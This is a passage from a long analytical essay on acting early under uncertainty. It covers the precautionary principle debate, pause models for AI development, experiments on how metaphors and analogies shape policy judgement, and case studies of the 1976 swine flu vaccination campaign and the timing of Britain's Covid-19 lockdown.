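Many environmental laws and treaties respond to Collingridge's dilemma with the *precautionary principle*, but versions of the principle vary greatly in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials and activists issued at a meeting in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established and placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

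*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) is the best-known attack on the strong version. It objects that the principle gives no guidance, rather than that it leads to too much regulation, because regulating, not regulating and everything in between all create risks. For example, releasing an AI model that finds software flaws may help attackers, while withholding it may leave hospitals with flaws they could have repaired. A principle that forbids any step not proven safe would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind.

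The objection mostly doesn't apply to the Rio wording, which rules out one bad argument for delay and calls for measures to be cost-effective. It is therefore consistent with the threshold, but it gives officials little help beyond what the threshold already gave them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend a stronger precautionary principle. He starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, with all probabilities unknown, maximin favours the second. Gardiner takes from John Rawls three conditions for using the rule: the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about what the riskier option might add, and the riskier option's worst outcome is unacceptable. He also requires the threat to be credible. An article in Lawfare argues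 on similar grounds that AI is a prime case for precautionary regulation, and that policymakers should not wait until they can quantify the costs and benefits.

In a 2024 paper, Sunstein replies that the argument for maximin depends mostly on the condition about small gains. People should of course avoid a possible catastrophe if they lose almost nothing by doing so, but eliminating the worst cases for AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He adds that supporters of maximin once used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as examples, and that these examples now look badly out of date. Yet he rejects the standard economists' objection that the rule assumes infinite aversion to risk, and he accepts that officials may face a new technology with no sound basis for assigning any probability to its outcomes. He would have them ask how much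 worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it.

On that test, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A permanent ban on frontier AI fails Gardiner's condition for anyone who expects large benefits from the technology, but a duty to report serious incidents nearly meets it. Defenders of precaution can also point to a collection of cases, which Sunstein himself cites, in which governments responded too slowly to real risks, including asbestos and sulphur dioxide. However, the editors looked for late responses, so the collection does not show how often governments are late.

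### What growth does to a delay

Early action is most valuable when the danger multiplies. Infections that double every 3 days grow about 25-fold in 14 days, by the same arithmetic as for the office fire. If a lockdown on the day of the warning would stop an outbreak at 1,000 cases, the same lockdown two weeks later would stop it at about 25,000. Acting after one week would cut that to about 5,000, which is why researchers have argued so much over the timing of Covid-19 measures.

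Advocates of early AI regulation often apply the same calculation to AI capabilities. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, in line with AISI's estimate of under five months for some hacking tasks, it grows about sixfold during a 12-month legislative process.

The two figures measure different things, although the second looks like a slower version of the first. Every infection is a harm and causes further infections, so preventing one early also prevents all those that would have followed from it. Completing a longer task is not in itself a harm, and an AI system that does so does not pass the ability on to other systems. The damage depends on who has the system, what they want, and how well their targets are defended. Harm could grow much more slowly than the capability measure if defenders use the same tools to repair their software. It could also stay near zero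 for years and then jump once a system can complete the last step of an attack that still required people. Either way, a government that decided to wait will have to revise its estimate of *b* before the year is over.

Growth also affects what a delay in AI development would achieve. A *moratorium*, meaning an agreed or ordered temporary halt, averts harm only if people use the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Gan takes the starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month full-speed run to AI that outperforms top experts. These numbers are the group's judgements rather than measurements.

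In that scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the proposed limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17.2 months even if the developer used all its computing power for safety. Gan examines a plan that puts safety first and then follows the full-speed development path. It works because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a developer that starts a year late can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. When safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep both the danger and the delay within the limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of the value over five years.

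The 8% depends on Gan's starting numbers. With different numbers, the share of harm a pause averts would still depend on how productive safety research is, which Gan notes nobody has measured in these terms. The model also separates the danger of building a stronger system, which a pause stops, from the danger of running the present one, which continues every month.

### Most panics were wrong

Some critics would reject the argument at an earlier step, the estimate of *p*. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics and says the earlier ones all proved wrong. It cites a magazine's 1964 announcement of an age of famine and the belief in the early 1970s that the planet could not support 4 billion people, half of today's population. A September 2026 commentary from GZERO Media adds printing, radio and television to the list. Both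 argue from a *base rate*: if most warnings of a certain type were false, the next one probably is too.

This is a sound way to choose a starting probability, and it can change the decision. If one warning in twenty proves right, *p* is 5%, which is below the example's break-even point of 6.25%, so the government should keep its 5 billion.

The usual reply is that the losses are unequal. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability falls to 0.625%, and doing nothing is justified only if fewer than one in 160 past warnings was true. Nobody has counted, and the result would depend on what the person counting accepted as a warning. Lewis, for example, exempts nuclear weapons from his rule. He also counts as a panic a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, although one began within months and, by his figure, killed seven million. Sunstein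 quotes a more basic doubt from Keynes, that people assume the present is a better guide to the future than past experience would justify.

Unequal losses alone do not justify acting early either. Anyone can imagine a loss large enough to outweigh any base rate, which is why Gardiner requires a credible threat, and sweeping measures can also go very badly. False alarms may also do more harm than the measure itself if people stop listening to warnings. Commentators often illustrate this worry with the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against an influenza epidemic that never came. The base-rate argument is strongest against expensive measures. GZERO Media's commentary uses it to dismiss talk of the apocalypse but still calls for an international body to govern AI, modeled on a central bank.

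### Measures that are cheap to reverse

Besides acting now or waiting, a government can spend a little now to learn faster and to respond faster later. Suppose we change the original example so that an unprepared government could avert only 30% of the loss by acting late, but one that had spent 0.5 billion on training staff and passing the necessary law in advance could avert 60%.

| What the government does | Value if later evidence is certain | Value if later evidence is right 80% of the time |
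|---|---|---|
| Acts now | 3 | 3 |
| Waits unprepared | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Prepares, then waits | 5 | 3 |

Preparing is clearly the best choice when the evidence is conclusive, but it is no better than acting at once when the evidence is weaker, because the government then responds to some false alarms and misses some real dangers. Any funding for response therefore has to come with funding for testing.

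Reporting duties and testing capacity give governments better evidence. A rule that developers must report serious incidents and the abilities of unreleased models takes some staff time and requires them to give up some secrecy, but a legislature can repeal it with few lasting effects. The worst problem with waiting for evidence about AI is that developers often have it before governments do, and a reporting rule helps with that. A testing institute takes longer to build and to dismantle, but its equipment and expertise remain useful even if the danger it first looked for turns out to be small.

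Conditional triggers shorten reaction time because a legislature passes a strict measure in advance, and most of the burden falls only if the trigger is met. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a variant for regulators who do not know what companies have learned privately, in which the regulator loosens or tightens caps on development as it becomes more or less confident of safety. A tax on research performs less well in the worst case, because a company that gets no bad news may stay just optimistic enough to keep going.

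AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* instead recommends that officials write rules for particular uses of AI and concentrate on redressing harm after it happens. This approach costs little, avoids many false alarms, and is probably enough where victims can be compensated, as with a faulty loan decision. But it does nothing about harms that nobody could compensate. A trigger for action could help with those harms if it works before they occur, but only if testers can agree on a result that shows the danger is close.

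## Experiments on whether analogies change judgement

People estimate the probabilities in these calculations, and a comparison with an old danger can influence their estimates. Psychologists can test for this by giving two groups the same problem with different comparisons and seeing whether their answers differ. Khong could not run such a test on the Vietnam meetings, because he could not repeat them without the analogies.

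### Munich, Vietnam and the Gulf

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich tested whether analogies change judgement using an invented foreign crisis. Students read about a small democracy facing an aggressive neighbour and said how the United States should respond. One version of the story contained incidental reminders of the 1930s, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and the other contained reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. Students who read the 1930s version were more in favour of intervening.

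How refugees travel has no bearing on whether an intervention would succeed, so by Bartha's test these likenesses should not have influenced the students' judgement. Some students may have taken the details as hints about what sort of crisis the researcher had in mind, a fairly sensible way to read a short story with little else in it. A minister in a real crisis has much more relevant information, but also advisers and opponents who deliberately keep pointing out such likenesses.

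Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, studied how people fill in an analogy once they have accepted part of it. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, many people compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, but this left open whom the other leaders and countries corresponded to. In a survey and an experiment, people tended to match leaders and countries consistently. Those who matched President Bush with Churchill tended to match the United States with wartime Britain, while those who matched him with Roosevelt tended to match the country with the United States of the 1940s. A further experiment, using science-fiction stories, gave similar results.

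These experiments measured how people matched the two cases, not which policy they wanted. Still, they suggest that an audience persuaded of one similarity may accept several others that the speaker hasn't argued for. Someone who agrees that an AI laboratory is like a nuclear power station might also assume that there will be one identifiable accident, at one site, with an operator who knows that it has happened.

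### Crime as a beast or a virus

The most disputed experiments are about crime. For *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) wrote a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the copies described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and half as a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both. The researchers had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or virus. Those people wanted to hunt down the beast and kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading.

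Readers of the crime report partly applied these remedies to crime. Among 485 students at two Californian universities, 74% of those who read crime described as a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read it described as a virus. The rest mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor influenced their answer. Most cited the crime statistics, which could not have caused the difference because both groups read the same ones.

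Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four more experiments with online participants. A single word, "beast" or "virus", in the first sentence was enough to produce a similar gap. When participants instead thought of a synonym for one of the words and then read a report without any metaphor, there was no effect, so the word mattered only when it described crime. The metaphor also influenced which part of the city's problem people wanted to investigate, but not when it came in the last sentence. The researchers concluded that a metaphor works by organising the information people read after it.

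Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that there had been no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had made readers harsher or the virus metaphor had made them milder. They added a version that began "Crime is a problem" and also tried removing other phrases, such as "defense systems", that might have reinforced the metaphor. In four experiments with a total of 1,790 people in the Netherlands and the United States, they found no effect of the metaphor.

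The researchers did find that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. On a scale from 0 (both preferred measures are reforms) to 2 (both are enforcement), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. The first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect of the metaphor, but the fourth, with 1,026 people, was designed to be large enough to have a good chance of detecting one.

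In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015), the original researchers attributed the conflicting results to one of the five policies on offer, neighbourhood watch and community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement, but on a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people's rating of it fell from 59 in 2011 to 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform and pooled part of the other team's data with a new experiment, 34.0% of people who read the beast metaphor chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor.

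The new ratings are a fair reason for this change. However, the old coding gave the opposite result, making virus readers appear harsher, and a finding that reverses when one answer is reclassified isn't very robust. Another new experiment in the reply, which offered only police patrols and education reform, provides better evidence. The effect returned but was small, with a Cohen's w of 0.09. Cohen's w measures how far two groups' choices differ, and researchers conventionally call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

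The table below gives the share of answers that favoured enforcement. Where people ranked several policies, it counts their first choice. For Steen and colleagues, it uses the old coding of neighbourhood watch.

| Experiment | Answers counted | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: metaphor in several phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Same paper: one word in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
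| Same paper: synonym task, no metaphor | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| Same paper: which issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Same paper: as above, metaphor in the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014: largest experiment | 1,026 in three groups | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: two policies only | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky emphasised that the metaphor made more difference than party affiliation, with a gap of about 18 percentage points between metaphors and 8 or 9 between parties. In the two-policy experiment of 2015, party made more difference, with a gap of 22 points between Republicans and Democrats and less than 8 between the two metaphors. If a committee of twenty responded like the 2015 participants, the choice of metaphor would change the answers of one or two members, which would affect the decision only if the committee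 were almost evenly split.

A government committee may not respond like the participants in these experiments, nearly all of whom were students or people who answer online surveys for small payments. They spent a few minutes on a fictional city and had no reason to check anything. Officials know more about their subject and have to defend their decisions, which should make a single word less influential. But they also hear the same comparison for months, and an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot measure the effect of that repetition.

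### Metaphors in politics more generally

Other researchers have pooled experiments on many topics besides crime in Addison. Earlier overviews found metaphorical messages more persuasive than literal ones, but Brugman, Burgers and Vis point out in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* that these overviews mostly covered changes to individual words. Metaphors can also be conveyed through concepts, as when a journalist reports an election as a contest, with constant attention to who is ahead, but uses no sporting terms. Their meta-analysis, which statistically pools many experiments, covers both kinds of metaphor. It includes only experiments in which some participants received a non-metaphorical message, so it leaves out the 2011 crime experiments.

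Pooled averages may be too high because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that find none. But experiments may test weaker language than politicians use. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, reports that the metaphors scholars analyse in real political speech are typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments.

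A metaphor such as calling crime a virus adds only a word, whereas an argued analogy, such as comparing AI with Covid-19, usually comes with facts about how fast infections grew and the consequences of locking down late. Finding that single words have small effects therefore does not show that argued analogies do too. If an argued analogy did have a large effect, that would not show that the audience had been misled, because people may be responding to the facts that come with it, and may be right to.

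### Descriptions of AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) say in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that researchers have run few controlled experiments on how language affects people's views of AI. They ran one with 815 Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. Some read a version that described the systems in human terms, for example that nobody fully understands "how they think". Others read the same content in plainer terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them".

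The human terms made little or no difference. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control, whether AI will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. On 12 of the 13 measures, there was evidence that the two wordings had similar effects. The result on the other measure was inconclusive.

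A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a warning that its capabilities might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers report *Bayes factors*, which give how many times more probable the results are if opinions changed than if they did not. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change, which could be modest even when the factor is very large.

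The result for safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of the change could have come from the questions. The question about society was the same both times. The evidence for a change in views on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, even though participants had just read several pages of warnings. The nuclear comparison was only one passage among many, and the experiment cannot show what people would have thought without it.

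Hou and colleagues did not ask about support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, measured that support but varied the design of the regulation, not the description of AI. Even the less popular designs averaged above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more than others did.

Frightening articles may increase support for regulation, but the two studies together do not show that they do. People who already worry about AI may differ from others in many ways, and someone whose opinion of AI has dropped after half an hour of reading may not want a new law. An alarming comparison also has less room to add support where most people already favour regulation. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the metaphors people choose for themselves. *From tools to thieves* (2025),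 a study of metaphors for AI collected from the public, notes that some people describe AI as a tool or an assistant while others see a threat to their livelihood. People who call AI a thief may do so because they already feared for their jobs.

None of this shows whether calling AI a weapon, a race or a pandemic-scale risk changes support for a particular rule. Researchers could test this by presenting the same proposal with each of these descriptions and with no analogy. Until there are reliable results from such tests, there is not enough evidence to claim either that these analogies drive public demand for AI regulation or that they make no difference.

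### Whether people can correct for an analogy

Neustadt and May recommended listing similarities and differences, and Goodman recommends borrowing from several precedents. None of the experiments described above tested either remedy. The closest are those that showed people a full list of possible responses, which could help because someone who has read about crime as a beast might not think of schools. The list did not remove the effect in the 2011 experiment that asked people what to investigate, or in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), where people chose among ready-made policies and the effect sizes were about 0.15 to 0.17. However, a list of policies only reminds people of alternatives and, unlike a list of differences, gives them no reason to doubt the comparison.

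Noticing a metaphor does not seem to protect people from its influence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled three of the crime experiments in 2015 and found that about 65% of the 1,123 participants could recall the metaphor they had read. Their answers followed it neither more nor less than those of participants who could not recall it. The order of a briefing may matter more, since the metaphor had no effect when it came after the facts. That result comes from one online experiment, and Steen and colleagues found no effect even with the metaphor at the beginning, but putting the facts first does no harm.

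Better evidence for listing differences comes from research on another bias, the tendency to judge studies by whether one agrees with the result. In 1984 the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little, but the bias shrank when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study as favourably if it had found the opposite. Listing how AI differs from a pandemic is a similar exercise, as long as the person doing it looks for reasons to reject the comparison.

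The case for using several analogies rests on experiments about solving puzzles. In 1983 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found that people who compared two stories with the same underlying solution were more likely to apply it to a new problem than people who had read only one. The comparison helped them see what the stories had in common. But a government choosing among past emergencies doesn't know which ones contain the right solution, whereas both of these stories did. If it compares AI with a pandemic and a spreading fire, it will notice that a fast response helps with both, and it may become more confident that the same is true of AI. Comparing AI with two emergencies that favour different policies would be more useful.

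## Pandemics: the 1976 swine flu campaign and Covid-19

In 1976 American officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 2020 the British government did not order people to stay at home until 23 March, and a public inquiry later concluded that acting a week earlier would have saved thousands of lives. In both cases officials had only weeks to decide how to respond to a new respiratory virus. Writers on AI have cited Covid-19 both for and against early action, and the events of 1976 are a useful test of both arguments.

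### An outbreak on one army base

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, began to fall ill. The state's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet the senior army doctor that they had influenza, and the doctor sent him samples to settle it. Several contained that winter's ordinary flu strain, but Goldfield's laboratory could not identify the virus in others. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that four soldiers, one of whom had died after an overnight hike, had caught swine flu.

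The fullest account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which Joseph Califano commissioned soon after becoming health secretary in 1977. Richard Neustadt later wrote *Thinking in Time* with Ernest May, and Harvey Fineberg was a physician. Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed many participants, all of whom knew by then that the epidemic had not come.

CDC's scientists had good reasons to worry. The virus seemed to be passing from person to person, hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it, and it resembled the virus that specialists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Many specialists also expected a pandemic about once a decade. One of the most respected, Edwin Kilbourne, had just predicted the next for about 1979, based on those of 1946, 1957 and 1968.

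By March investigators had found 13 sick soldiers, one of whom had died, and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no human outbreak anywhere else. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus Strains* gives a later estimate of about 230 soldiers infected over three weeks, after which the virus vanished. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, a review of published studies, gives a reproduction number of 1.2 for the outbreak, meaning that each infected person infected 1.2 others on average. An outbreak grows only while this number is above 1, and nobody could have known in March 1976 that it was barely above 1 in crowded barracks.

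### How a possibility became a certainty

CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not say so at the meeting. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

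The day before, CDC director David Sencer and his staff had discussed storing the vaccine and rejected the idea. A flu shot takes two weeks to work, but an infected person falls ill within days, so they feared air travellers would spread the virus across the country before doctors could respond. A colleague from another agency also pointed out to Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

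In a memorandum of 13 March, Sencer called a swine flu epidemic a "strong possibility" and asked for a single "go or no go" decision on both making enough vaccine for 213 million people and giving it to them within three months. Only the manufacturing was so urgent, because companies grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), they would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that time of year and been unable to resume production for months.

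Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how likely the epidemic was, and an official replied, "Unknown". Mathews then wrote to the White House budget director that the 1918 virus was expected to return and would kill a million Americans. Most committee members had privately put the chance of a pandemic at no more than one in five. Within five days Mathews was describing it as nearly certain, although nobody had learned anything new about the virus.

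Participants still disagreed thirty years later about who had brought up the 1918 pandemic. Sencer and Millar write that CDC deliberately played down the comparison, and they blame a memo from Mathews's staff for raising it. Walter Dowdle, who had run CDC's laboratory, recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that nobody at the committee meeting equated the new virus with the old one, while the news media speculated widely. But Sencer had listed the 1918 death toll under "Facts" in his own memorandum. The toll was a fact about 1918, but no laboratory test could show whether the new virus was as deadly, so its severity belonged to what Hesse called the neutral analogy.

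President Gerald Ford wanted to hear from scientists himself, and on 24 March he met a group that his staff had assembled with advice from Sencer and others. Alexander was not invited. Everyone supported the programme in a show of hands, and when Ford asked for objections, there was a long silence. One expert later told Neustadt and Fineberg that he regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon and asked Congress for $135 million.

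### A campaign without an epidemic

Congress provided the money within weeks, but insurers would not cover the vaccine makers against lawsuits. A bill to solve this made little progress until early August, when people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania began dying of an unknown disease. For a few days it seemed that the disease might be swine flu. The CDC ruled that out on 5 August, but Congress passed the bill anyway, and Ford signed it on 12 August.

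Vaccination finally began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after receiving shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. CDC's Donald Millar explained that among people in their early seventies, 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die each day. If a million of them had been vaccinated, more than 100 would have died within a day by coincidence. Officials had discussed such deaths beforehand but decided not to tell the public about them, because they feared fewer people would get vaccinated.

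In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and is occasionally fatal. Other states soon reported more cases, and officials stopped the campaign on 16 December to investigate. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the usual estimate for the 1976 vaccine, about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. Sencer and Millar say the campaign reached 45 million people, which implies about 450 extra cases. Doctors would have accepted that risk during an epidemic, but that autumn they found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

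### What was wrong with the decision

Vaccination could have been the right decision even though no epidemic came. Suppose there was a 2% chance that the virus would spread and a 2% chance that, if it did, it would be as deadly as in 1918. The chance of both is one in 2,500. With Mathews's figure of a million deaths, that is an expected loss of 400 lives. Early in 1977 officials estimated that the vaccine caused one death for every 2 million people vaccinated, so vaccinating the whole country would have killed about 107 people. If both chances were 20%, the expected loss would be 40,000 lives. These figures overstate the campaign's benefit, since the vaccine would not have prevented every death and antibiotics would have saved many people who would have died in 1918. But they also leave out milder epidemics, which were more likely. If the odds were near the top of this range, preparing was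 clearly right.

The alternative was to make the vaccine and wait. Whether that was better depended mostly on how much harm late vaccination could still prevent, which officials never settled. Sencer's staff thought it could prevent very little. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg afterwards that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had reappeared. The campaign vaccinated 6.4 million people in the second week of November, and at that rate reaching everyone would have taken 33 weeks. This supports the view of Sencer's staff, although doctors and patients would presumably have moved faster during an epidemic, as Congress did when it briefly thought one had begun.

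In *Reflections*, the final chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have started manufacturing vaccine at once but made mass vaccination depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also wanted expert committees to answer the question Alexander had raised about what evidence would make the government change course, and what it would do instead, which Neustadt and May later recommended to policymakers as "Alexander's Question". Because nobody had answered it in March, Ford had no basis for reconsidering in July. His advisers had told him at the start that the probability of a pandemic was unknown, and they could still say so after months without a new case.

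Sencer, whom Califano dismissed in February 1977, never accepted that the government had acted wrongly. Sencer and Millar argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, and that the programme's $137 million was trivial compared with the cost of a pandemic. But even they call the decision to begin vaccinating because of Fort Dix "worthy of serious question and debate".

Their calculation leaves out the damage to the CDC's reputation. Neustadt and Fineberg thought it was serious, because the agency might one day warn of a real disaster and not be believed. But their evidence comes mostly from journalists and officials in Washington. They write that the effects on the general public seem to have been small and may even have been positive, since millions of people had now heard of flu shots. The campaign is therefore weaker evidence than people often assume for the idea that one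 false alarm makes the public ignore the next warning.

### What governments knew in early 2020

On 31 December 2019 health authorities in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan that day to check passengers for symptoms, before anyone had established that the disease passed between people. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the second week of January, which allowed laboratories elsewhere to design tests. On 20 January Chinese officials confirmed that people were infecting one another, and three days later they closed off Wuhan. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January.

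South Korea and the United States both found their first cases around 20 January. A week later, South Korean officials met test manufacturers and asked for a test they could approve quickly, and they approved the first one on 4 February. In the United States, the CDC sent out test kits with a faulty component, and regulators did not let most other laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. The American government had restricted travel from China at the start of February, but it then had few ways to find out where the virus was already spreading.

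By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 and South Korea about 900, and neither had imposed a national lockdown. Speed was probably only one reason for the low death tolls. Taiwan is an island, South Korea's only land border is closed, and people in both places were quick to wear masks. Both governments had also changed their laws and procedures after recent epidemics, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2015. Even so, Taiwan's first measure is a good example of acting before a danger is established. If the outbreak in Wuhan had come to nothing, the measure would only have delayed passengers on a few flights.

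The British government had the same public information. Baroness Heather Hallett, the chair of the public inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in her November 2025 report. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month, and that work slowed during the school half-term break. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025), written for the British Medical Association, reports Hallett's finding that ministers had failed to appreciate the scale and urgency of the threat.

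British officials also underestimated how far their own epidemic had advanced. On 12 March the government's chief scientific adviser said Britain was perhaps four weeks behind Italy, but later death counts put it only about two weeks behind. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March, according to Radio Royal's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of Covid pandemic threat*. The mandatory lockdown followed a week later, 53 days after the international emergency was declared.

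### The cost of a week

The UK Covid inquiry concluded that starting the lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 up to 1 July 2020. Arab News' *UK Covid inquiry says thousands of lives could have been saved* notes that this figure comes from modelling. It amounts to 48% of first-wave deaths in England. For comparison, NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025) gives more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 in the United Kingdom up to the end of 2023.

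American researchers had already done a similar calculation. In May 2020 Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University built a model of infections spreading between American counties and fitted it to reported cases, deaths and travel data. They then ran it again with the same restrictions starting a week earlier. In the first version of their paper, they estimated that this would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55% of those reported, and that starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000.

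In both models, a week's delay roughly doubled deaths, whereas infections that double every three days grow fivefold in a week. One reason for the difference is that people had begun to keep apart before governments ordered them to. The main dispute is over the effect of this early distancing. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and argued that infections in Britain were probably already falling before the lockdown on 23 March. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that infections started to fall only with the lockdown.

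If Wood is right, the mandatory order matters less than the inquiry's figure suggests. But people would still have been safer if they had started keeping apart a week earlier, whether or not the law required it. Both models also assume, more questionably, that people would have complied just as well when they had heard of far fewer deaths. Some of the deaths that an earlier lockdown would have prevented by July might instead have happened the following winter, before most people were vaccinated. The models are good evidence that the delay increased deaths, but the exact number is much less certain.

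The restrictions also did a lot of harm and cost a lot of money. Hallett concluded that lockdown left "lasting scars", especially on children. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues pooled 42 studies from 15 countries in 2023 and found that pupils had lost about a third of a year's learning. The British government spent around £70 billion on the wages of people whose employers had sent them home. Only some of the economic damage came from the restrictions, though. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. They found that visits to businesses fell by about 60%, mostly because people were afraid, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall.

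Acting earlier would not necessarily have meant more restrictions. The UK Covid Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) states that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, also thought that earlier restrictions could have made the lockdown shorter. The experience of Taiwan and South Korea makes this plausible, but Britain locked down twice more before vaccines were widely available, and a shorter first lockdown would not by itself have prevented the later ones.

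### Three arguments from Covid-19 to AI

In February 2026 the technology entrepreneur Matt Shumer published *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay that millions of people read. Shumer (2026) asks readers to remember February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, and how the world changed about three weeks later. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase. He compares the two because in both cases a few people see a large change coming while most dismiss them, and he infers that the change from AI will come soon and suddenly.

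This inference is weak, because people also dismiss warnings that turn out to be wrong. In March 1976 some CDC staff privately thought the swine flu programme was crazy, and they were closer to the truth than the people giving the warning. To support his prediction, Shumer would need to identify a feature that was present in February 2020 and absent in March 1976. The obvious candidate is harm that was already growing. By the end of February 2020 thousands of people in China had died of Covid-19, and outbreaks had begun in Italy, Iran and South Korea.

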